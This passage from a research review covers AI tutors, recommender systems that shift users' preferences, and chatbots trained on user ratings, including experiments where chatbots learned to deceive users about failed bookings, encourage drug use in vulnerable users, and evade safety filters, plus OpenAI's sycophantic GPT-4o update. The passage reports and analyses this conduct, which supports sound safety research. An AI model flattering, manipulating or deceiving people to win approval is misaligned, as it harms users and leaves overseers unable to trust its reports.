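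These scores still come from simulated students and automatic judges. EDUARDO's simulated student is a language model that stays the same throughout training, and it doesn't get discouraged, run out of working memory or have the misconceptions of a 14-year-old. The trained tutor also offers too little encouragement, because encouragement earned it no reward. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes a general trade-off between frequent and delayed rewards. Frequent rewards are easy to learn from but easy to game. Delayed rewards are closer to real learning, but they are noisy and depend on how realistic the simulated student is.

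### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also steer learning through its choice of problems, even if the chatbot's instructions stay the same. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Turkish study. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Half of the students worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while software chose the difficulty of each problem for the rest.

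Chung and colleagues described each student with three numbers for each part of the course: how well they started, how good they could become, and how fast they improved. Ordinary knowledge tracing would have failed here because beginners rarely write a working program on their first try, so it would have recorded one wrong answer after another and estimated that nobody was learning. The software kept a range of estimates for the three numbers and reweighted them after every problem. A language model supplied much of the evidence by counting the student's serious attempts and rating their conversations with the chatbot, since a student who asks what a line of code does is probably learning more than one who asks for the answer.

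To choose a problem, the software simulated many sequences of difficulty levels and picked the one with the best predicted performance. It gave the student a problem at the first level in that sequence, then planned again based on how the student did. The finger-movement study described earlier used much the same method to choose practice targets.

The final exam was on paper, in person and without any devices. Among the 770 students analysed, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (p < 0.05), enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues equate this gain to six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students in strong school systems normally improve by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year. This conversion is rough because nobody measured how much Python a student in Taipei normally learns in a year.

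Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations from adaptive problems, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with adaptive problems completed about as many problems as the others, but spent more time and made more attempts. They also had more productive conversations with the chatbot, even though everyone used the same one. A problem at the right level probably makes a student more willing to work on it and less eager to ask for the answer. Statistically, the extra time accounts for nearly all of the gain, but time wasn't randomly assigned, and more motivated students may both work longer and learn more.

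This is among the best evidence that an AI system can plan a student's learning, because the exam tested what students could do without help months after the course began. It doesn't show that the chatbot itself helped, since all the students had it.

### Missing feedback in human-AI studies

Most research on people working with AI has given little attention to whether they learn. A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined how much chance people in those studies had to learn. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 ever gave people the correct answer after a decision. Without this feedback, participants had little chance to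 find out when the AI was reliable.

Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. They measured synergy, in standard deviations, as how much better the person and the AI did together than the better of the two did alone.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations seem to do harm when people can't check them, because an explanation can make bad advice more convincing. They may help when people can check them, since someone who sees how the advice turned out can learn which explanations to trust.

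The evidence for this is limited. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without it, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Only three of the ten studies examined how people's use of AI changed over time. The others reported averages over the whole session, which would hide any improvement.

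Even a clear result would concern a different kind of learning from the one the Turkish exam measured. Someone can get better at judging when to trust an AI, and so improve the team's score, without getting any better at doing the task alone.

### Withholding an answer the student asks for

A tutor that gives a hint to a student who asked for the solution puts a later goal ahead of what the student wants now. It at least does so openly, because the student can see that they haven't got the answer. Whether the tutor is entitled to do this depends largely on what the student agreed to beforehand.

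The Taipei students had joined a certificate course, knew that the certificate depended on a written exam, and had given informed consent to take part in the study. A chatbot that made them try first was helping them do what they had signed up for, even if it sometimes annoyed them. The people in Liu and colleagues' experiments were earning a few dollars for a short online task and had no reason to want to be better at fractions, so refusing them the answer would have served somebody else's idea of what was good for them. A developer with a deadline may resemble either group, depending on whether they need to understand the code later, and the assistant can't tell unless it asks.

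A student who agrees to the goal of learning maths may still object to a tutor that refuses to give solutions, perhaps because they learn well from worked examples. It would be fairer to explain this rule at the start and let the student change it. The Turkish students couldn't see their chatbot's instructions, and the researchers assigned the chatbot versions by class.

Hidden steering is harder to defend on educational grounds. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 224 university students worked in 97 online groups to write a film plot. Some groups included an AI that posed as a teammate. When the AI was contrarian, the discussion contained more challenge and reflection, which teachers often want. But the students were less satisfied with their teamwork and felt less safe speaking up, and their creative work was no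 better. They also couldn't have agreed to be challenged by an AI, because they didn't know one was in their group.

Students' prior agreement also justifies withholding answers only to the extent that it helps them learn. The Turkish chatbot was meant never to give the full solution, however long a student had struggled, and its users did no better in the exam than students with textbooks. The Taipei chatbot was allowed to give answers after a student had made a real effort, a rule that is easier to justify to a beginner who can't yet use a hint. Some students also have good reasons to ask for an answer, such as checking work they have already done.

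Students can misjudge how much they are learning, which makes it hard for them to decide when to ask for the answer. Students with the plain chatbot in Turkey did worse in the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the safer version thought they had done better than the control group, but they had not. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time than the control group to have the chatbot, about two minutes more for the plain version and nearly four for the safer one. A tutor trained on students' ratings could therefore become pleasant to use without teaching them much, a problem that also affects chatbots trained on their users' approval.

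People sometimes judge correctly how much they have learned with AI. Developers in Shen and Tamkin's study reported learning less when they had used AI, and their quiz scores were also lower. They may have found it easier to judge because they were experienced programmers who knew what it feels like to understand a library.

A tutor could occasionally ask students to solve a similar problem alone before it answers their next request, which would give them better evidence of what they can do without help. Students who fail would see for themselves why they should accept a hint, while those who succeed were probably right that they only needed the answer.

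## Predicting and penalising preference change in recommender systems

An exam taken without AI can show whether a tutor helped, because each question has a right answer. Recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products a person sees next, have no such test. If someone who used to watch cooking videos now watches mostly politics, the platform's records show only that they are still watching. They may have found a new interest on their own, or the recommender may have led them to one that is easier to satisfy.

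*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that platforms address changes in users' preferences before they release a new recommender. A platform would use its records to predict how users' preferences would change with the new system and how they might have changed without it. It could then penalise the system for the difference during training. The researchers tested the method only on simulated users, but later experiments with real social media feeds are relevant to some of its assumptions.

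### User tampering

Earlier work had simulated feedback loops, in which a recommender learns from clicks on items it chose itself, so its past choices affect what it learns next.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studied recommenders that learn to change their users to get more reward later, which it called user tampering. By its definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if its recommendations didn't affect people's preferences.

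In their simulation, a program recommended 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. Seeing articles from the opposing side made the simulated users more likely to click on articles from their own. With a left-wing user, the program spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out which way the user leaned. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. This made the user more partisan, so the left-wing articles that followed earned more clicks. The program used similar tactics on every type of user except the centrist.

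Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising reaction into their simulated users, basing it loosely on studies of social media. Their result therefore shows that a learning program can find and use such a reaction if people have it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts taking a model of preference change from earlier work, as they did, with the approach of Carroll and colleagues, who tried to learn from data how preferences change.

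### Inferring preferences from choices

Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a list of the same length, x. Engagement is the dot product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the first number stands for comedy and the second for politics. For a user with preferences (0.8, 0.6), engagement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 with a satirical video described by (0.6, 0.8), and 0.6 with a purely political one described by (0, 1).

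At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a selection of items, and the user picks one. The platform can record the slate and the choice but not the preferences behind it. A click on a political video says little about someone's taste if nearly everything on the slate was political. To get from choices to preferences, the researchers assumed a choice model:

P(x | s, u) ∝ s(x) · exp(β u·x)

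Here s(x) is the share of the slate made up of items of type x, and β is how reliably the user picks what suits them. Suppose half of a slate would give the user an engagement of 1 and the other half 0.5. With β at 1, the user picks the better type 62% of the time, for an average engagement of 0.81. With β at 4, they pick it 88% of the time, and the average rises to 0.94. A recommender rewarded for engagement therefore earns more reward from more predictable users.

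A transformer network takes a user's past slates and choices and estimates how likely each possible set of preferences is. The choice model uses this estimate to predict the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network so that these predictions give high probability to the choices users made. Tian and colleagues used a similar approach to infer operators' beliefs about a robot arm from their commands.

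The network can then simulate an unreleased recommender. It estimates a user's preferences from their history, the recommender picks a slate, and the software draws a likely choice from it. The software adds the slate and the choice to the history and repeats the process. Many runs give a range of paths the user's preferences might take.

The choice model is the weakest assumption here. Carroll and colleagues argue that without it, or something like it, the problem is too hard to solve, because a platform would have to use the same clicks to learn both how people choose and how their preferences change. When they gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice model, it still estimated preferences nearly as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. Larger errors in the choice model made its estimates worse. A platform could detect some of these errors, because a bad choice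 model also tends to predict choices badly. But different sets of preferences can lead to the same choices, and correct predictions would not then show which set was right.

### Two baselines for harmless change

Carroll and colleagues listed a few kinds of preference change that they considered fairly safe, called them "safe shifts", and treated large departures from them as a warning. They did not try to define a bad change in preferences.

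The first safe shift is no change, so the baseline is the user's initial preferences. This is easy to understand, but it counts every new interest as suspicious, including one the user picked up from a friend. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same difficulty about a related proposal to reward a recommender according to a fixed model of what the user used to like. Someone who had become interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

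The second safe shift allows preferences to change. Ideally, the researchers would compare a user with someone who could consider all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they used a random recommender instead. "Natural preference shifts" are the changes a user would go through if the system picked items at random from everything on the platform.

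A random feed removes the recommender's strategy, but the platform still influences what people see. If most of its videos are about one subject, a random feed will mostly show that subject. It would also make the few things a person cares about hard to find among thousands that they don't, which might change the person in unnatural ways. And a good recommender could help someone find a hobby they would never have come across at random, but it would be penalised for this under the random baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

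Both baselines have a further problem with existing users, because earlier recommenders have already influenced their preferences. The researchers therefore trained additional networks to estimate what a user wanted at the start of their recorded history and how those preferences would have changed with a different recommender. These estimates can go back only as far as the records do, and they were generally less accurate than the method's other predictions. The penalty depends on them because it compares each user with a hypothetical version of that user.

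### The distance and the penalised objective

To measure how far a recommender has moved someone from a safe shift, Carroll and colleagues look at the items the person chose and score them twice. One score uses the preferences the person has now, and the other uses the preferences they would have had under the safe shift:

D = Σₜ (uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ)

D sums over all the steps and averages over the choices the user is likely to make. It is large when users like what they are choosing but would not have liked it otherwise.

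D isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because it can be zero when preferences have changed, and it can be negative. In the experiments, preferences are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between a preference and an item. If a user's preferences move from 130° to 70° and the user picks an item at 100°, the item is 30° from both the old and current preferences. It scores 0.87 under each, so D is zero. If the preferences move only to 100° and the user picks an item at 130°, the item scores 0.87 under the current preferences and 1 under the old ones, so D is negative.

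The penalised objective subtracts both distances from engagement. Let E be engagement, I the score of the same items under initial preferences, and N their score under natural shifts. With penalties of strength a and b, the recommender's reward is

E − a(E − I) − b(E − N) = (1 − a − b)E + aI + bN.

The right-hand side is a weighted average over the preferences of three versions of the user: the one who exists now, the one who first arrived, and the one who would have developed with a random feed. When a and b are both one third, each version counts equally, which is the balance Carroll and colleagues used, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect training. If a and b add up to 1, the user's current preferences have no weight. Choosing a and b means deciding whose preferences matter, which can't be settled mathematically.

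### What the simulated recommenders did

The experiments used 10,000 recorded trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training the network and the rest for checking it. All the simulated users started with preferences close to 130°. The researchers made users more predictable when their preferences were around 80°, and much more predictable when they were around 270°. With a random feed, users mostly drifted towards 80°, but a recommender could score higher by moving them to 270°.

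It could do this because the simulated users expected future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they gradually adopted preferences that would be easier to satisfy with what they expected to see. A recommender that kept showing one kind of item could therefore make these users want it.

Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored the recommenders using the true rules for how the simulated users behaved. The two distances in the table come from subtracting each score from engagement.

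| Recommender | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under natural shifts | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |

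The ordinary long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but the items its users ended up choosing had about zero value when judged by their initial preferences. Users with a random feed would, on balance, have disliked those items. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction but less strongly, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's distance from initial preferences was −0.93, meaning that its users chose items that suited their original preferences better than their current ones. Users' preferences still moved somewhat, but the recommender kept serving their original ones. A penalty meant to stop a system from changing people's preferences can thus reward it for ignoring changes that have already happened. Taking the absolute value of the difference at each step would remove this reward,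 but D could still be zero when preferences have moved.

Penalising preference change reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the ordinary myopic system's. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree.

### How much the simulation can show

The researchers say they built the simulation to give the recommender an incentive to manipulate users. They made one region of preferences more rewarding for the recommender than the rest and gave it a way to lead users there. This is a reasonable way to test a safeguard, since one can't see whether it works where nothing goes wrong. But neither the size of the problem in the table nor the 30% loss can be assumed to hold on a real platform. If users are equally predictable whatever they like, a recommender has less to gain by changing their preferences, and so loses less by leaving them alone.

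The scoring also favoured the penalised system. Carroll and colleagues added up engagement and the two safe-shift scores and treated the total as their best measure of the recommender's value to users. On this measure the penalised long-horizon system scored 16.05 and the ordinary one 6.33. But the penalised system was trained to maximise this total, while the ordinary one was trained on engagement alone, so the penalised system's higher score is unsurprising. The plots of users' preferences over time are better evidence, because they show preferences staying closer to both baselines with the penalty. An independent measure, such as whether users would have agreed to the change beforehand, would have been stronger still, but these simulated users had no opinions about how their preferences changed.

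They were simple in other ways too. They had to pick something from every slate and could not close the app. Their expectations of the feed changed, but their beliefs about the world never did. A "preference" was whatever explained the current choice. Of the layers Kanwal and Tran describe, this is closest to an immediate want, so a recommender could leave such preferences unchanged while weakening someone's longer-term goals.

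### When the system has to learn what users are like

A real platform doesn't know the rules by which its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with the network trained on the recordings. They used it to train recommenders and to estimate the recommenders' scores, then compared these estimates with the scores under the true rules.

| Long-horizon recommender | True total score | Estimated total score |
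|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the true users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 |

A recommender trained with the penalty on the learned user model did almost as well with the true users as one trained with the penalty on those users directly. The estimates also put both penalised systems far above both unpenalised ones, but reversed the order of the two penalised systems, which were close together.

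The estimates were least accurate for the systems that changed users most. For the unpenalised recommender in the first row, the network estimated the score under natural shifts at 2.05, but the true score was −1.09. It estimated the distance from natural shifts at 3.53, less than half the true 8.58. A platform using such estimates to choose the better of two recommenders would still have chosen correctly, but a platform that approved any recommender with an estimated distance below a fixed limit could have approved one that moved users more than twice as far as estimated.

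The recordings were also unusually helpful because the recommenders that produced them didn't choose slates to suit the user. According to the paper's appendix, half came from a recommender that picked among different kinds of slate at random, and half from one that showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time and a randomly picked slate otherwise. The data therefore resembled a randomised experiment, and much of it was close to the random feed that served as a baseline. Real platforms mostly record people looking at what the system already expected them to like, which makes it much harder to tell how much the feed changed people and how much it reflected what they already liked.

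### An unfamiliar taste or a new one

A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how this can go wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night use of the app. For a randomly assigned group of users, the platform gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

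Luo and colleagues argue that some of these users had always liked celebrity videos but had seldom seen any, so the recommender had little evidence of this. Once the campaign supplied that evidence, the recommender showed them more of the same kind, and they stayed up to watch.

On this account, the campaign changed the recommender's estimate of people's preferences, not the preferences themselves. But the clicks would look much the same if the campaign had given people a new taste. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that repeatedly choosing something may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both. A penalty based on initial preferences would require distinguishing between these, and a user's early records can't reveal a taste for something the feed never offered. If the network estimated that these users had no interest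 in celebrities, the penalty would discourage the recommender from showing them something they had wanted all along, though in this case that might incidentally have helped them sleep.

### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have also changed people's feeds at random and asked them about their attitudes afterwards. These experiments measured political views and feelings rather than preferences for one kind of video over another, but unlike the simulations, they provide evidence that a change in ranking can change real people's attitudes.

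In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or anti-democratic attitudes. For a week during the 2024 US presidential campaign, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees.

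In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a longer test of five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some moved constructive posts up, and others added news or posts that might appeal to both Democrats and Republicans. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the four researchers behind the preference-shift penalty, also worked on this study.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users in the summer of 2023 to keep X's own feed setting on either algorithmic or chronological for about seven weeks. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

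| Experiment | People | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | Fewer hostile posts for a week | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party | No significant effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 | More hostile posts for a week | 2.48 degrees colder | No significant effect |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Five new rankings over six months | Gap in warmth between own and other party down by about 1.5 degrees | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2 and X +0.32 minutes a day |
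| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 | Algorithm switched on for some | Views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Engagement up by 0.14 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 | Algorithm switched off for some | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The numbers of people include the comparison groups. In each case, the effects are differences from people whose feed stayed as it was.

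These effects are small, and some of the estimates are imprecise: the 95% interval for the 2.11 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Stray and colleagues found significant effects on only three of the ten main outcomes they had registered in advance. Their participants felt warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own. Two of the five rankings significantly reduced polarisation when analysed separately: one moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down, and the other added news. Small effects on individuals could still matter across a whole platform, particularly since the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

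The studies disagree about which attitudes a feed can change. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on feelings towards the parties, but the other two studies did. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such feelings change slowly, though a ranking designed to target them can apparently change them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement in a personalised ranking increased polarisation.

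Engagement fell much less than in the simulation. Stray and colleagues even found that people spent more time on X with the new rankings. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged political stereotypes.

According to the preprint of the first study, 74.2% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). These participants had agreed to an experiment on their feeds, whereas ordinary users get no such notice when a platform changes its ranking. The results suggest that platforms can't rely on users to notice such changes and complain.

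### Switching the recommender off does not restore the baseline

The difference between the effects of switching X's algorithm on and switching it off matters for the choice of baseline. People who gave up the algorithm did not move back over seven weeks towards the views they would have had without it, which suggests that a feed's influence can continue after people stop using it.

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative political activists. The chronological feed also shows posts from these accounts, so the algorithm still influences what users see after it is off, through accounts that they in one sense chose for themselves. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher in these users' chronological feeds than in those of people who had never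 switched.

Another possible explanation is that people who change a default also react differently to a new feed. Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had deliberately chosen the chronological one. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

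A platform can't find out how people would have developed without its recommender by turning it off now and watching what they do. If someone has used the system for years, it has already helped shape the starting point for both their "initial preferences" and their "natural shifts". A cleaner baseline would require randomly assigning new users to different feeds from their first day.

### No published test on a platform

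No platform appears to have published a test of penalising a recommender for shifting its users' preferences. Outside researchers ran the reranking experiments above and chose which kinds of post to promote or demote. None of these researchers trained a recommender to keep its users' preferences close to a prediction of how they would otherwise have changed.

Platforms could run such a test. For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and changed which kinds of title it recommended to them for five weeks. But that experiment was about what people watched, and platforms' own tests tend to measure use. For example, *DrEM* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a new ranking method on a short-video platform. The test measured retention, viewing, likes and similar behaviour, and the reported improvements included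 a rise of about 0.12% in time spent on the app. A company that works for gains of this size would need a strong reason to try a penalty that reduced engagement by 30% in simulation, even if the real reduction turned out to be far smaller.

Long-horizon recommenders are already in use, without any measurement of the preference changes that worried Carroll and colleagues. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender whose design assumes that today's recommendations affect what the user will be like tomorrow. One change to its training raised watch time by 0.85%. The survey notes that nobody showed the gain came from planning around such effects, or measured how users' preferences developed.

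A direct test would randomly assign new users to an ordinary recommender, a penalised one or a random feed. Many people with the random feed would probably leave, and those who stayed might not have changed in the same way as those who left would have. Comparing only the first two groups would avoid this problem, and it wouldn't require a model of users' minds. The platform could occasionally show everyone the same randomly chosen slate of items and record what they chose. Because users were assigned at random, a consistent difference between the groups' choices would show that the two recommenders had changed people differently. To learn which change was better, the platform would have to ask the users.

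## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbot developers can ask users directly whether they liked an answer, while recommender developers have to infer this from clicks. Many chat programs have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and a company can use the ratings as a reward in training. The ratings are free and plentiful, but training on them rewards anything that makes a user press thumbs-up. That could be giving good advice, but it could also be flattering the user, making a false report or changing the user's mind.

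### From a conversation to a changed policy

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to send their sister an angry message. The chatbot can agree that she deserves it or ask how she might see the quarrel. In this invented example, 70% of users give a thumbs-up when it agrees, compared with 50% when it asks the question. At first, the chatbot agrees in 20% of these conversations.

In 1,000 conversations, the chatbot agrees 200 times and gets 140 thumbs-ups, and it asks the question 800 times and gets 400. Agreement makes up 20% of all answers but 26% of the approved ones. If the developer trains the next version to imitate approved answers, that version will agree 26% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.4, the ratio of the two approval rates (70% and 50%), so agreement rises to 41% after three rounds and 88% after ten.

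This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering chatbot. Users gave their ratings before they knew how things went with the sister, so training doesn't take the outcome into account. The rating is also the same whether the 70% who approved all wanted agreement from the start, or only half of them did and a persuasive answer won over the rest. Training therefore rewards changing people's minds as much as it rewards pleasing them.

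### A model trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such training can change a chatbot's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model that already had safety training, and trained it on four kinds of conversation. A second language model played the user and rated the answers.

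| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Support for giving in | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: a booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and having a good time | Leave out the risks |
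| Politics: the user's question reveals their views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model wrote thousands of opening situations for each kind. In every round of training, the simulated user scored the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO doesn't need anyone to compare two answers to the same question, so it suits the kind of feedback companies get from users. The updated model then held new conversations for the next round.

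The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one example, the trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, and gave advice on how to hide it. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

None of this required a long horizon, since most conversations lasted one or two turns and the model earned its reward almost at once, like a recommender that serves clickbait. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-run influence more effective.

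### When only 2% of users are easy to influence

Most people with a gambling problem would probably not reward a chatbot for telling them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of simulated users. Some gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest to sound advice. The researchers also gave the model notes about each user, describing the first group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

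Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat nearly everyone else properly. To see why, suppose easily influenced users rate encouragement 9 and caution 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and caution 8. A model that can tell the groups apart gets the highest ratings by encouraging the easily influenced users and cautioning the rest.

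| Policy | Average rating with 2% easily influenced users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Cautions everyone | 7.94 |
| Encourages only the easily influenced | 8.02 |

Selective encouragement scores highest, so training favours it if the model can tell the users apart. But it raises average satisfaction by only 0.08 points, and a company tracking that average would see a slightly better chatbot.

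The notes nearly stated which users were easy to influence, so the model could easily tell them apart. In further tests, half the users were easy to influence and the researchers changed the clues. When the notes differed only in saying that one group liked red and the other blue, the model learned to use that difference, and faster than it had with the original notes. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to work out during the conversation which users were easy to influence. It was less certain, so more of the harm fell on users who didn't reward harmful answers. It gave such answers to 75% of the easily influenced users and 20% of the others.

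Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. One fictional user, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, asked whether to take a little to get through the week's shifts. The model recommended taking some when its notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, after reasoning that it should "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy." It warned him against relapse when the notes instead described him as willing to examine his addiction. In its written reasoning, the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence of a deliberate plan, because the prompt pushed the model hard to produce motives and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

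### Safeguards that hid the problem or moved it

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only a little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But the model's scores on public safety tests improved, which made it look safer than it was.

Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard measures of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language. When 2% of users were easily influenced, there was no difference in scores. General tests rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful answers.

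For the second safeguard, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, filtered out harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting success, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

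The filter missed many of these cases even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive. A filter removes the tactics it recognises, and training then reinforces whichever remaining tactic gets the highest ratings. Filtering can therefore reduce the number of harmful answers while making those that remain harder to find.

### What simulated users can show

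These experiments show that a common kind of training can quickly teach an initially safe chatbot to find and exploit a weakness in its raters. They can't show how many real people have such weaknesses, or how often real chatbots exploit them, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The researchers acknowledge that it was unrealistic for the harmful choice to always turn out pleasantly in the advice conversations and for the booking tools to fail every time.

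The 2% result weakens this objection, since it requires only that a few users reward bad answers. The booking case requires even less, because any user who can't see the error, however independent, might thank a chatbot for a booking that doesn't exist.

Experiments with simulated users also reveal little about lasting change in people, because simulated users don't exist after the conversation and so can't come to regret the advice or want something else. Williams and colleagues call the behavior they found "feedback gaming", which they distinguish from changing the user's own standards. In the therapy conversations, the model rewarded a desire the user had already expressed. Only the advice conversations tested whether the model could sway a user's decision, and in those it greatly increased the share of users who did the harmful thing.

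The researchers didn't test their models on real users, which would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify. A few months after they published, a company's update to its chatbot provided some evidence from real use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users found the updated model strikingly eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

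OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The weight given to each training signal matters because different signals can give the highest score to different answers. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 0.2 higher. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once user ratings make up more than a third of the total weight. A developer could pass that threshold with a small change to the weights, without removing any safeguard.

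OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass. OpenAI released the update because of these results and later called this the wrong decision.

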